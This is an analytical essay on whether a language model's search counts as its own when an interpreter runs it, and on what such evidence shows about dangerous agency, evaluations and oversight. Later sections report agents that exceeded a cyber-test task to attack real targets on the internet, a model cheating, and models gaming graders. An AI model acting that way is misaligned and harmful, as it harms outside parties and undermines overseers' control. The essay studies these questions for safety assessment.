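*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark 2025) describes Digital Andy, a system that combines an OpenAI model with a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When a user asks a question, a separate app finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Without the database, the model's answer to "Who is Otto?" covered the Germanic origins of the name, but with the database, its answer identified the man with the notebook.

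Smart and colleagues discuss two ways in which Digital Andy differs from Otto. One is that the model could produce some of the material without the database. For example, it could identify Otto when they told it to answer as Andy Clark. They don't think this matters much, as long as the model uses the passages it receives. Many people who can work out 777 × 999 in their heads use pen and paper anyway, and the paper is still part of the calculation. The same would apply to a model that could solve a small river-crossing puzzle in text but writes a program to reduce the risk of error.

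The other difference is that Otto decides to open his notebook, while Digital Andy's app fetches the passages before the model receives the question. The app also takes in the question and displays the answer, so we could just as well say that the model is part of the app. Smart and colleagues therefore doubt that Digital Andy is an extended system, although they disagreed among themselves about how much this difference matters. The difference doesn't arise for newer models that decide when to use a tool.

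Experiments with solver programs differ in the same way. In Song and colleagues' test, the model didn't choose to use the interpreter and was never given the result, much as Digital Andy never chose to consult its database. By contrast, o4-mini in ChatGPT could detect that its river-crossing method had failed and try another. The harness still ran the code and returned the output, but which code it ran depended on what the model had written.

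Smart and colleagues also compare language models with people, much as the critic who would write a script does. In 2020, other researchers reported that GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10 but gave 50,000 as the solution to x + 40,000 = 100,000. Smart and colleagues couldn't reproduce this error with a newer ChatGPT, but they accept that language models, like unaided human brains, are poorly suited to some calculations. If it is sensible for a person to use a calculator, they ask, why not let a language model use one too?

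The requirement that users automatically trust their tools is a problem here. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which is about people who use language models, points out that Otto doesn't check his notebook, but a sensible user does check a model's answers. A model used well is therefore "consulted, not extended".

Requiring automatic trust gives an odd result for solver programs. GPT-4o trusted its faulty program for getting 20 pairs across a river, while o4-mini tested its first method and rejected it. If automatic trust made a tool part of its user, GPT-4o's program would belong to it more fully than o4-mini's did, although o4-mini used its program far better. Automatic trust is a poor requirement for a search that might have gone wrong, though it may be a reasonable one for stored beliefs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's account of "AI extenders",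 which doesn't require it.

The model and its tool can also be described as a new system. *The Library Theorem* (2026) calls a transformer with an indexed set of files "not a transformer with a tool but a different cognitive system". This holds only if the model consults the files. If it skips them because it is confident of the answer, it relies on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Treating the model and tool as one system lets us say that the system searches, and leaves open whether the search belongs to the model.

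### Authorship, control and dependence

Ownership of a program's search is better treated as three questions than as one: who wrote the search (authorship), who sets its goal and uses its result (control), and what the model can still do without the interpreter or other tool (dependence). Much of the disagreement comes from merging these questions. Their answers can differ, and each can be a matter of degree.

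Clark and Chalmers say that removing an external part makes a system less competent, just as removing part of the brain would, and they treat this as a sign that the part belongs to the system. For Schepanowski and Ling, a drop in performance without code would instead suggest that the ability had belonged to the code. The same drop fits both views, so it can't establish whether the search belongs to the model, though it does tell us what to expect when the tool is missing.

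A calculator is the simplest case. Its makers designed the procedure for multiplying, while the user decides what to multiply and what to do with the answer. Without the calculator, the user still knows which calculation would help and can usually do it by hand, though more slowly. But a calculator doesn't search, so using one to add up the cost of a trip leaves all the planning to the user.

If someone hires an expert to plan the trip instead, the expert does the searching. The client sets the goal, which may be no more than a wish for a holiday, but the expert interprets it, decides which options are worth considering and may refuse to go on. We would ordinarily say that the expert planned the trip, although Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's accountant or collaborator could hold some of that person's beliefs, given enough trust and reliance. Likewise, when a weak language model passes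 its problem to a stronger one, or the model emails a mathematician, the stronger model or the mathematician does the searching.

Guo and colleagues gave their models a finished solver. The researchers had written the search and set the goal, so the solver was more like outside help than the models' own program. A model that describes a problem in a formal language for an existing planner has more control, because it decides how to express the goal and which facts to include. But it hasn't written the search, so a good plan is mainly evidence that the model formalized the problem well.

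A model has a stronger claim to authorship when it writes its own search program, though the claim is often weaker than it seems. A model that writes a breadth-first search for River Crossing has probably seen hundreds of similar programs. That alone isn't a reason to deny it credit, because human programmers also learn breadth-first search from textbooks. The puzzle-specific parts, such as the safety rule or the decision to count people instead of naming them, are better evidence of what the model contributed. Models also differ in how much control they have over the search. A model that reads the program's output can change the goal or the method, which a model in Song and colleagues' test could not do.

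How much such a model depends on the interpreter varies widely. In River Crossing with three pairs, the search reaches 37 positions, and at most 21 boatloads could leave from each, so there are fewer than 800 checks. At 30 tokens per check, a model could write out the whole search in under 24,000 tokens. In the Codoku run, Claude's program made 96 million random attempts at one part of the puzzle. At 30 tokens per attempt, writing them out would have taken nearly 3 billion tokens, so Claude could not have done that search in text.

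When a model searches in its reasoning text, it proposes the moves, checks them and decides when to back up, without relying on an interpreter. The search therefore does well on authorship and control, even if the model checks the moves badly.

| Case | Authorship | Control | What is left without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Its makers, though it does no search | User | Knowing what to calculate, and usually a slower method |
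| Hired expert | Expert | Shared between client and expert | The goal, and perhaps little else |
| Solver supplied by researchers | Researchers | Mostly researchers | 17% to 42% of the longer puzzles |
| Existing planner, with the model describing the problem | The planner's makers | Mostly the model | The description, and any search the model can do in text |
| Search program written by the model | Model, often using known methods | Model, if it sees the output | The program as text, and any search the model can do by hand |
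| Search in reasoning text | Model | Model | Everything, since there is no interpreter |

### Why text might count when code does not

The last row leaves out a problem with excluding tools, which is that a model's reasoning text isn't in its weights either. After the network produces each token, ordinary software adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer version. Without this loop, the network would get only one pass, which is too little for a long search. If an interpreter doesn't count because it is outside the weights, the text shouldn't count either, and without the text Schepanowski and Ling's models couldn't even have submitted a list of moves.

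So there must be some other reason for counting text but not code, possibly that text is always available. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the context window, which is all the text a model can take into account at once, as the working memory of the bare model. *The Library Theorem* rejects the comparison with human short-term memory because the mechanisms are too different. Whether or not the comparison holds, a language model can run without an interpreter but not without a context window. This is the portability argument again, and it has the same weakness. It gives a reason to study the model without an interpreter, but no reason to say that a search in an interpreter that is always available belongs to something other than the model.

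Training is an even less stable test. Developers train reasoning models to make good use of their own text, so the text might seem to be part of the skill, but they now also train models to write code and use its output. By this test, an interpreter would be external to older models but part of many newer ones.

A better reason is that text only stores the steps of a search, while an interpreter carries them out. When a model searches in text, its network produces every candidate, check and decision to back up. When it runs a program, the network writes the instructions once and the interpreter does the rest. Similarly, a person multiplying on paper has to do each step that a calculator would do for them.

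This distinction depends on what carries out the steps, and it doesn't always separate text from code. When Song and colleagues' models wrote out a program-like procedure in text, they also carried out every step themselves.

Text-only tests can also involve outside help. Software discarded bad moves in Schepanowski and Ling's retries and counted votes in Meyerson and colleagues' million-move Hanoi run, so some of the checking happened outside the model. Banning code is therefore not enough to isolate what the model does.

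The distinction also doesn't depend on what is physically inside the network. Suppose engineers built a breadth-first search into a network's layers by hand, as with the implant in Clark and Chalmers' example. The network would carry out every step of the search, but the engineers would have written the search. We could infer less about what the network had learned from an impressive plan it produced this way than from a clumsy search it had worked out for itself in text.

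A model may have done some of the planning even if an interpreter carries out the steps. Someone who builds a spreadsheet to compare 200 mortgages and picks one from the results has chosen a mortgage, even though the spreadsheet did all the arithmetic. They decided which costs to include and how to weigh a low rate against a long commitment. They would have made fewer of those decisions if they had accepted the top result on a bank's website.

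### Weights, text and interpreter

Whether a language model can search depends on what we include, such as a program it writes and runs. The same is true of whether people can multiply. Most people can't multiply two four-digit numbers at a glance, but they can do it on paper, with some risk of a mistake, and reliably with a calculator. None of these conditions is the true measure of whether they can multiply.

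A single pass through the weights alone has room for a short search at most. The puzzle experiments don't measure single-pass search directly, because writing down even a short plan takes many passes.

A language model can search by using its own text as notes, but the low scores on Sokoban and the 8-puzzle suggest that it does so unreliably. Those scores are the right evidence for judging what the network can do step by step with those notes.

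A model with an interpreter can search far more possibilities than one without, and its limits come mainly from how well it formalizes the problem and narrows the search. How much of this search is the model's also depends on who wrote the program and whether the model could act on the output. "GPT-4o with tools" could mean GPT-4o typing the command for Guo and colleagues' solver, or GPT-4o working out its own method for a river crossing. It got most of the puzzles right with the solver, though it did none of the planning, and failed at the river crossing, where it did plan.

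## What this means for judging dangerous agency

Some people find the puzzle failures reassuring. If a language model can't plan, they reason, an agent built on one can't plan its way around the people supervising it. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent can be dangerous in this way only if it has general-purpose search.
2. A language model with general-purpose search would have solved the puzzles.
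3. Working unaided, the models failed the puzzles.
4. An agent has general-purpose search only if the language model inside it has that ability unaided.

If all four premises are true, agents built on those models aren't dangerous in this way. The last premise is easy to overlook, but it's necessary because the puzzles tested language models and the conclusion is about agents.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, argues more carefully that dangerous artificial general intelligence is at least one major breakthrough away if language models can't do certain kinds of reasoning, making them larger won't soon fix this, and tools don't make up for it. Its author finds it hard to imagine an AI system carrying out a coup if it can't schedule a meeting with the copies of itself that are taking part.

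Tools can largely fix a language model's weakness at scheduling. With five participants and 40 possible one-hour slots, a program has only 200 calendar entries to check. Someone still has to find out who is free and persuade people to come.

The author has since become less doubtful about the models themselves. Four months after the post, almost none of the evidence the author had found most convincing still held for the leading models. In a review after 18 months, the author called the evidence for general reasoning significantly stronger, but still thought the question mattered a lot for how soon dangerous systems could arrive.

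### How far code undermines the argument

Code-mediated search most directly undermines the premise that an agent can search only if its model can search unaided. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that premise, and Khan and colleagues found one. When limited to text, o4-mini failed every river-crossing puzzle beyond the trivial ones, but it solved puzzles with two to five pairs when it could run Python.

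A weaker premise still holds, which is that an agent can search only for solutions to problems its model can formalize. This is somewhat reassuring, since many real goals are hard to turn into a test that a program can run. But it is reassuring only while models are bad at formalization, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on games without instructions suggest they are improving quickly.

Evidence from code also weakens the premise that a model with general-purpose search would have solved the puzzles. A model that can write a correct Tower of Hanoi program has a method for solving the puzzle, even if it makes mistakes when it lists the moves itself. The premise is more plausible for the 8-puzzle and Sokoban, where the main difficulty is finding a plan.

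It is doubtful that an agent needs general-purpose search to be dangerous, whether or not writing and running a solver program counts as such search. An agent that could plan only attacks on computer networks would fail Wentworth's requirement of breadth but could still do a lot of damage. Breadth matters more when an agent has to get past many different safeguards, some technical and some human.

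Refuting the argument doesn't show that the agents are dangerous, because a working solver program isn't evidence either way about whether an agent is disposed to do harm.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* also raises a practical doubt about tools. A model has to write out each tool call, wait for the result and read it, so a model that relies heavily on tools could be too slow. It compares this to a computer that keeps fetching data from its disk because the data doesn't fit in its fast memory.

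This is more serious when each call does more work. For 15-disk Hanoi, a few lines of code replace a very long list of moves, which saves the model a lot of time. An agent negotiating with someone would save much less, because it has to read each reply before planning the next step.

When a language model writes and runs a solver program, that is good evidence of what the system can do. It is not good evidence that the trained network itself searches for ways to satisfy an objective of its own, or that the system would keep pursuing a goal for days. People may worry about any of these, so whether the solver should change our view of an agent's danger depends on which worry we have in mind.

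### What a system can do

Search that a model runs in an interpreter counts in full toward what the agent could do, as long as the agent will have an interpreter when people use it, because the model and its tools act together. The main evaluators in 2026 test agents on this basis.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before an agent is likely to fail it. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The evaluators combine the model with a harness that gives it tools. They first test the agent on a small set of tasks, choose a suitable harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on tokens and time.

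The human experts generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, including the ability to run code if the agent has it. The Apple study, by contrast, did not let models run code, which nearly any programmer would do for the job.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. Such a curve has the form

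p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. METR would report a 50% time horizon of four hours and an 80% time horizon of one hour.

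The measure now more or less requires a model that can use tools. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. One reason, according to METR (2026), was that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that handles tool calls.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the ranges test whether an agent that already has some network access can carry out a long intrusion. In results from May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges AISI used, one of which has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying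 it had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access.

These results therefore show what the model can do when someone tells it to attack and gives it the means, but not whether it would attack without being told. AISI also capped the number of tokens in its cyber tests, and its researchers told Help Net Security that success rates without the cap would be too high to estimate time horizons reliably. Such a cap can make an agent look weaker than it is, just as a ban on code can.

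Neither METR nor AISI needs to settle whether the model or a program did the searching. But their tests have the same weakness as the puzzles, in that someone has usually done much of the formalization already. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that software can check. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

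METR has been trying to correct for this. In November 2026, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

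By contrast, the leading models are still improving quickly on tasks that software can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

OpenAI's internal figures are less impressive. Its November 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work because they favour tasks with a clear test of success.

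Part of this gap may come from how evaluators count the hours. METR's experts start each task with no background on the project, so a task that takes them a day might take an employee who knows the project only a few hours. Naam's point about selection still seems right, and is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon do a researcher's whole job. His point is less reassuring about cyber attacks, because an agent can usually tell whether it has got into a computer.

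Tests without code are still useful for judging danger, but their scope is narrower. They show roughly what an agent could still do if its operators took away the interpreter. Taking it away is a powerful safeguard if the agent's success rate on a harmful task would drop from 90% to 10%, but the operators need a different safeguard if the rate would only drop to 80%.

### Whether the network has an objective of its own

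Hubinger and colleagues worried that a trained network might itself search for ways to satisfy an objective, and that this objective might not be the one its makers wanted. Whether a language model writes and runs a solver program is a poor guide to whether its network searches in this way.

The River Crossing program's explicit objective is to empty the near bank. The model wrote the program because someone asked for a way across the river. That objective is gone once the program has returned a plan, and if the next request is for a crossword, the model writes a program with a different objective. The objective that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind would stay in the network and influence its behavior on both tasks.

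We learn little about whether a network has an objective of its own by seeing it write a solver when asked. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we think there is a 20% chance that it has such an objective, and that it would write a solver for 95% of puzzles either way. Seeing it write one leaves our estimate at 20%. Now suppose it does something nobody asked for, which a network with its own objective would do 10% of the time and one without would do 2% of the time. Our estimate should rise to 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 56%. The estimate changes in the second case because the behavior is more likely under one hypothesis than the other.

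A critic could reply that the program is the wrong place to look for the objective, because choosing a useful objective for the program is itself goal-directed. An agent that writes a program to find the cheapest train has presumably decided that price matters, and it may have done so to achieve something else.

This is a good objection, and the recursive structure of search helps explain it. Wentworth thinks there is a relatively high chance that trained systems will contain a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective as input. Such a search involves many temporary goals. For example, a route finder planning a trip to Seattle might first search for a way to Sacramento, and someone who saw only that search would learn little about the final destination. The goal in a solver program may also be temporary, so we would need to know what chose it and what it was for.

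When choosing what the program should do, the model could have simply followed the user's request. It could have acted from a habit acquired in training, such as writing a breadth-first search whenever a prompt looks like a puzzle. Or it could have compared several possible programs by how well each served the model's own objective. All three would produce the same River Crossing program. The critic is right that choosing an objective can be goal-directed, but we can't tell from the program whether it was.

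Varying the task and seeing what stays the same would be more informative. An agent might plan weekends, conferences and weddings by writing programs to rank the options. If its programs always gave extra points to one hotel chain that no user had mentioned, we would have some reason to suspect an objective that came from the agent. We would still have to rule out a simple habit, perhaps by checking whether the agent found new ways to favour the chain when the usual way stopped working.

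There is evidence that models sometimes pursue goals their users did not intend. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* notes that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly.

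That is one commentator's impression, and neither source shows that a network searches internally for high scores. Training that rewards high scores could also produce a collection of habits that tend to earn them. But both sources are relevant to the choice of objective, and a solver program can make a bad choice matter more, because it searches just as efficiently for the wrong thing.

### Pursuing a goal for days

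The River Crossing program finds one plan and stops. It wouldn't detect a failure while the plan was being carried out, such as the boat sinking at the fourth crossing. An agent that pursues a goal for days has to remember what it has done, notice when its plan no longer works, make a new one and have some reason to carry on. Wentworth treats recognizing when a plan needs updating as a part of problem-solving separate from general-purpose search.

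According to METR, an agent with a time horizon of eight hours has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert that long. This doesn't mean the agent can act on its own for eight hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could each do one.

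Long tasks do require some persistence, though. METR's typical example is fixing a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that can do this must keep track of its work and change its plan.

Agents used to be noticeably weak at long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that they often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than doing any single step. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* reports AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken's explanation that small failures add up. An agent that fails 5% of steps completes 15 in a row only about 46% of the time.

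If the same agent could recognize every failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, only 0.25% of steps would fail twice, and its chance of completing all 15 steps would rise to about 96%. The Apple test allowed no recovery after an illegal move. In many real tasks, a mistake only causes a delay, although some mistakes can't be undone.

Agents seem to be getting better at longer work. OpenAI reports that success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If such a task were just two shorter ones in a row, each with the 46% success rate OpenAI gives for two-to-four-hour tasks, we would expect only about 21%.

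This doesn't prove that the agents recover from mistakes, because some kinds of task may suit an agent whatever their length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR found something similar with GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

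Much of an agent's persistence comes from the harness, which stores notes, returns them to the model later and prompts it for another step until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Better memory settings alone nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. As with the interpreter, we should count this help when judging what the whole system can do, but be careful about crediting it to the network.

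The agent's reason to continue also comes from outside in these tests, since someone has set a task and the harness keeps prompting it for progress. Evaluators would need a different test to find out whether the agent wants to continue in any stronger sense. For example, they could cancel a task halfway through and watch whether the agent drops it or looks for ways to finish anyway. They would learn little about which it would do from seeing it write a solver.

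### Whether code is easier to oversee

If agents are going to search, it might be safer for them to search in code. The goal of the River Crossing program is a single line, and a reader can check which moves the program allows. A supervisor can require a review before a program runs, limit how long it runs, cut it off from the internet or take away the agent's interpreter. All of this is much harder with a search inside a neural network, where researchers have trouble telling whether a search is happening.

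Reasoning text falls somewhere in between. People or other models can read it, and such a review helped METR catch GPT-5 cheating and conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. But a model may reach an answer partly through steps it never writes down. When a program does the search, the interpreter carries out only the instructions it receives, so the steps have to be in the code or in other software that the code calls.

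This lets a reviewer compare what the user asked for with what the program searches for. If someone asks for a relaxing weekend and the program minimizes cost alone, the reviewer can see the mismatch before anyone books a hotel. The reviewer would find it harder to spot in a long stretch of reasoning, and could easily miss it in the final recommendation.

Being able to read the code helps only up to a point. An agent that writes 50 scripts of 100 lines each in a day produces 5,000 lines for someone to read. Another model could read them, but then its mistakes matter too. It can also be hard to tell what a complicated scoring formula will favour, even after reading every line.

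A more basic problem is that a harmless-looking program can serve a harmful purpose. The same code finds the quickest route to a warehouse for a delivery driver and for a burglar. A supervisor can read the program's goal in the code but not the model's reason for choosing that goal, so the supervisor also needs to look at the model's instructions, its reasoning and what it does with the result.

Withholding the interpreter would also make a coding agent much less useful to its operators, because it couldn't run code to test its work. This safeguard gets weaker as models get better at searching in text. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any tools, beat the best planner in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison.

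On balance, search in code is easier to inspect and control than the same search inside a network, so developers have a reason to prefer it. But it doesn't make the choice of goal any easier to supervise.

### An incident during safety testing

An incident in July 2026 provides a test of whether it matters where an agent searches. During a routine cyber evaluation, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems. The team found that some of the agents it was testing had gone beyond their task of solving a security challenge and targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions in total. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

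The agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to tamper with a shared software project. Willison (2026) notes that AISI was testing the models with their safety filters off, and quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

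These agents' access and their failure to stay within the task mattered directly, but where they searched for a plan did not. If one agent had worked out its plan entirely in reasoning text and another had written a program to find the same plan, both would have tried to do the same thing to the same target, and AISI would have counted both actions as unsanctioned. Without internet access, neither could have targeted anyone outside, however good its plan.

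Whether the agent planned in code or in text could still have mattered indirectly. A program can check far more options than a model can in text, so an agent with an interpreter might find a way in that it would otherwise miss. Reviewers might also have spotted an out-of-scope target in the code before the agent ran it. In this case, though, the data transfers alerted AISI, and monitoring transfers works wherever the agent does its planning.

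The incident is useful evidence about disposition. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If every run had an independent 8% chance of one, the chance of at least one in 20 runs would be about 82%, so an action that is unlikely in any single run can still be likely to happen somewhere in a large deployment. The real rate probably varies between models and tasks, and it might be lower with the safety filters on.

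The activity is weaker evidence that the networks had objectives of their own, because AISI had given the agents the goal of solving the challenge and they could have gone too far in pursuing it. The activity also doesn't show that any single agent kept going for days. AISI described it as sustained and dated it from 25 to 28 July, but that period covers many separate runs.

### Which search counts for which claim

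The table shows how much each form of search tells us about the three claims.

| Where the search happens | What the system can do | Whether the network has an objective of its own | Whether the system would pursue a goal for days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the network, in one pass | Counts, but there is room only for a short search | The most direct evidence, if the same objective guides the search across many tasks | Little evidence |
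| In reasoning text | Counts, even if operators withhold the interpreter | Some evidence, if the same unrequested goal keeps appearing | Some evidence, if the model notices failures and replans |
| In a program the model wrote | Counts if the agent can run code when people use it | Weak evidence, because the model writes the program's goal for one task | Little evidence, because the program stops once it has a plan |
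| In an existing planner or a solver that someone supplied | Counts if the agent will have the same software | Almost no evidence | Almost no evidence |
| Over many rounds of acting, checking and replanning | Counts, and comes closest to how people use agents | Weak evidence, but stronger if the agent carries on after someone cancels the task | The most direct evidence, especially if nobody is prompting the agent to continue |
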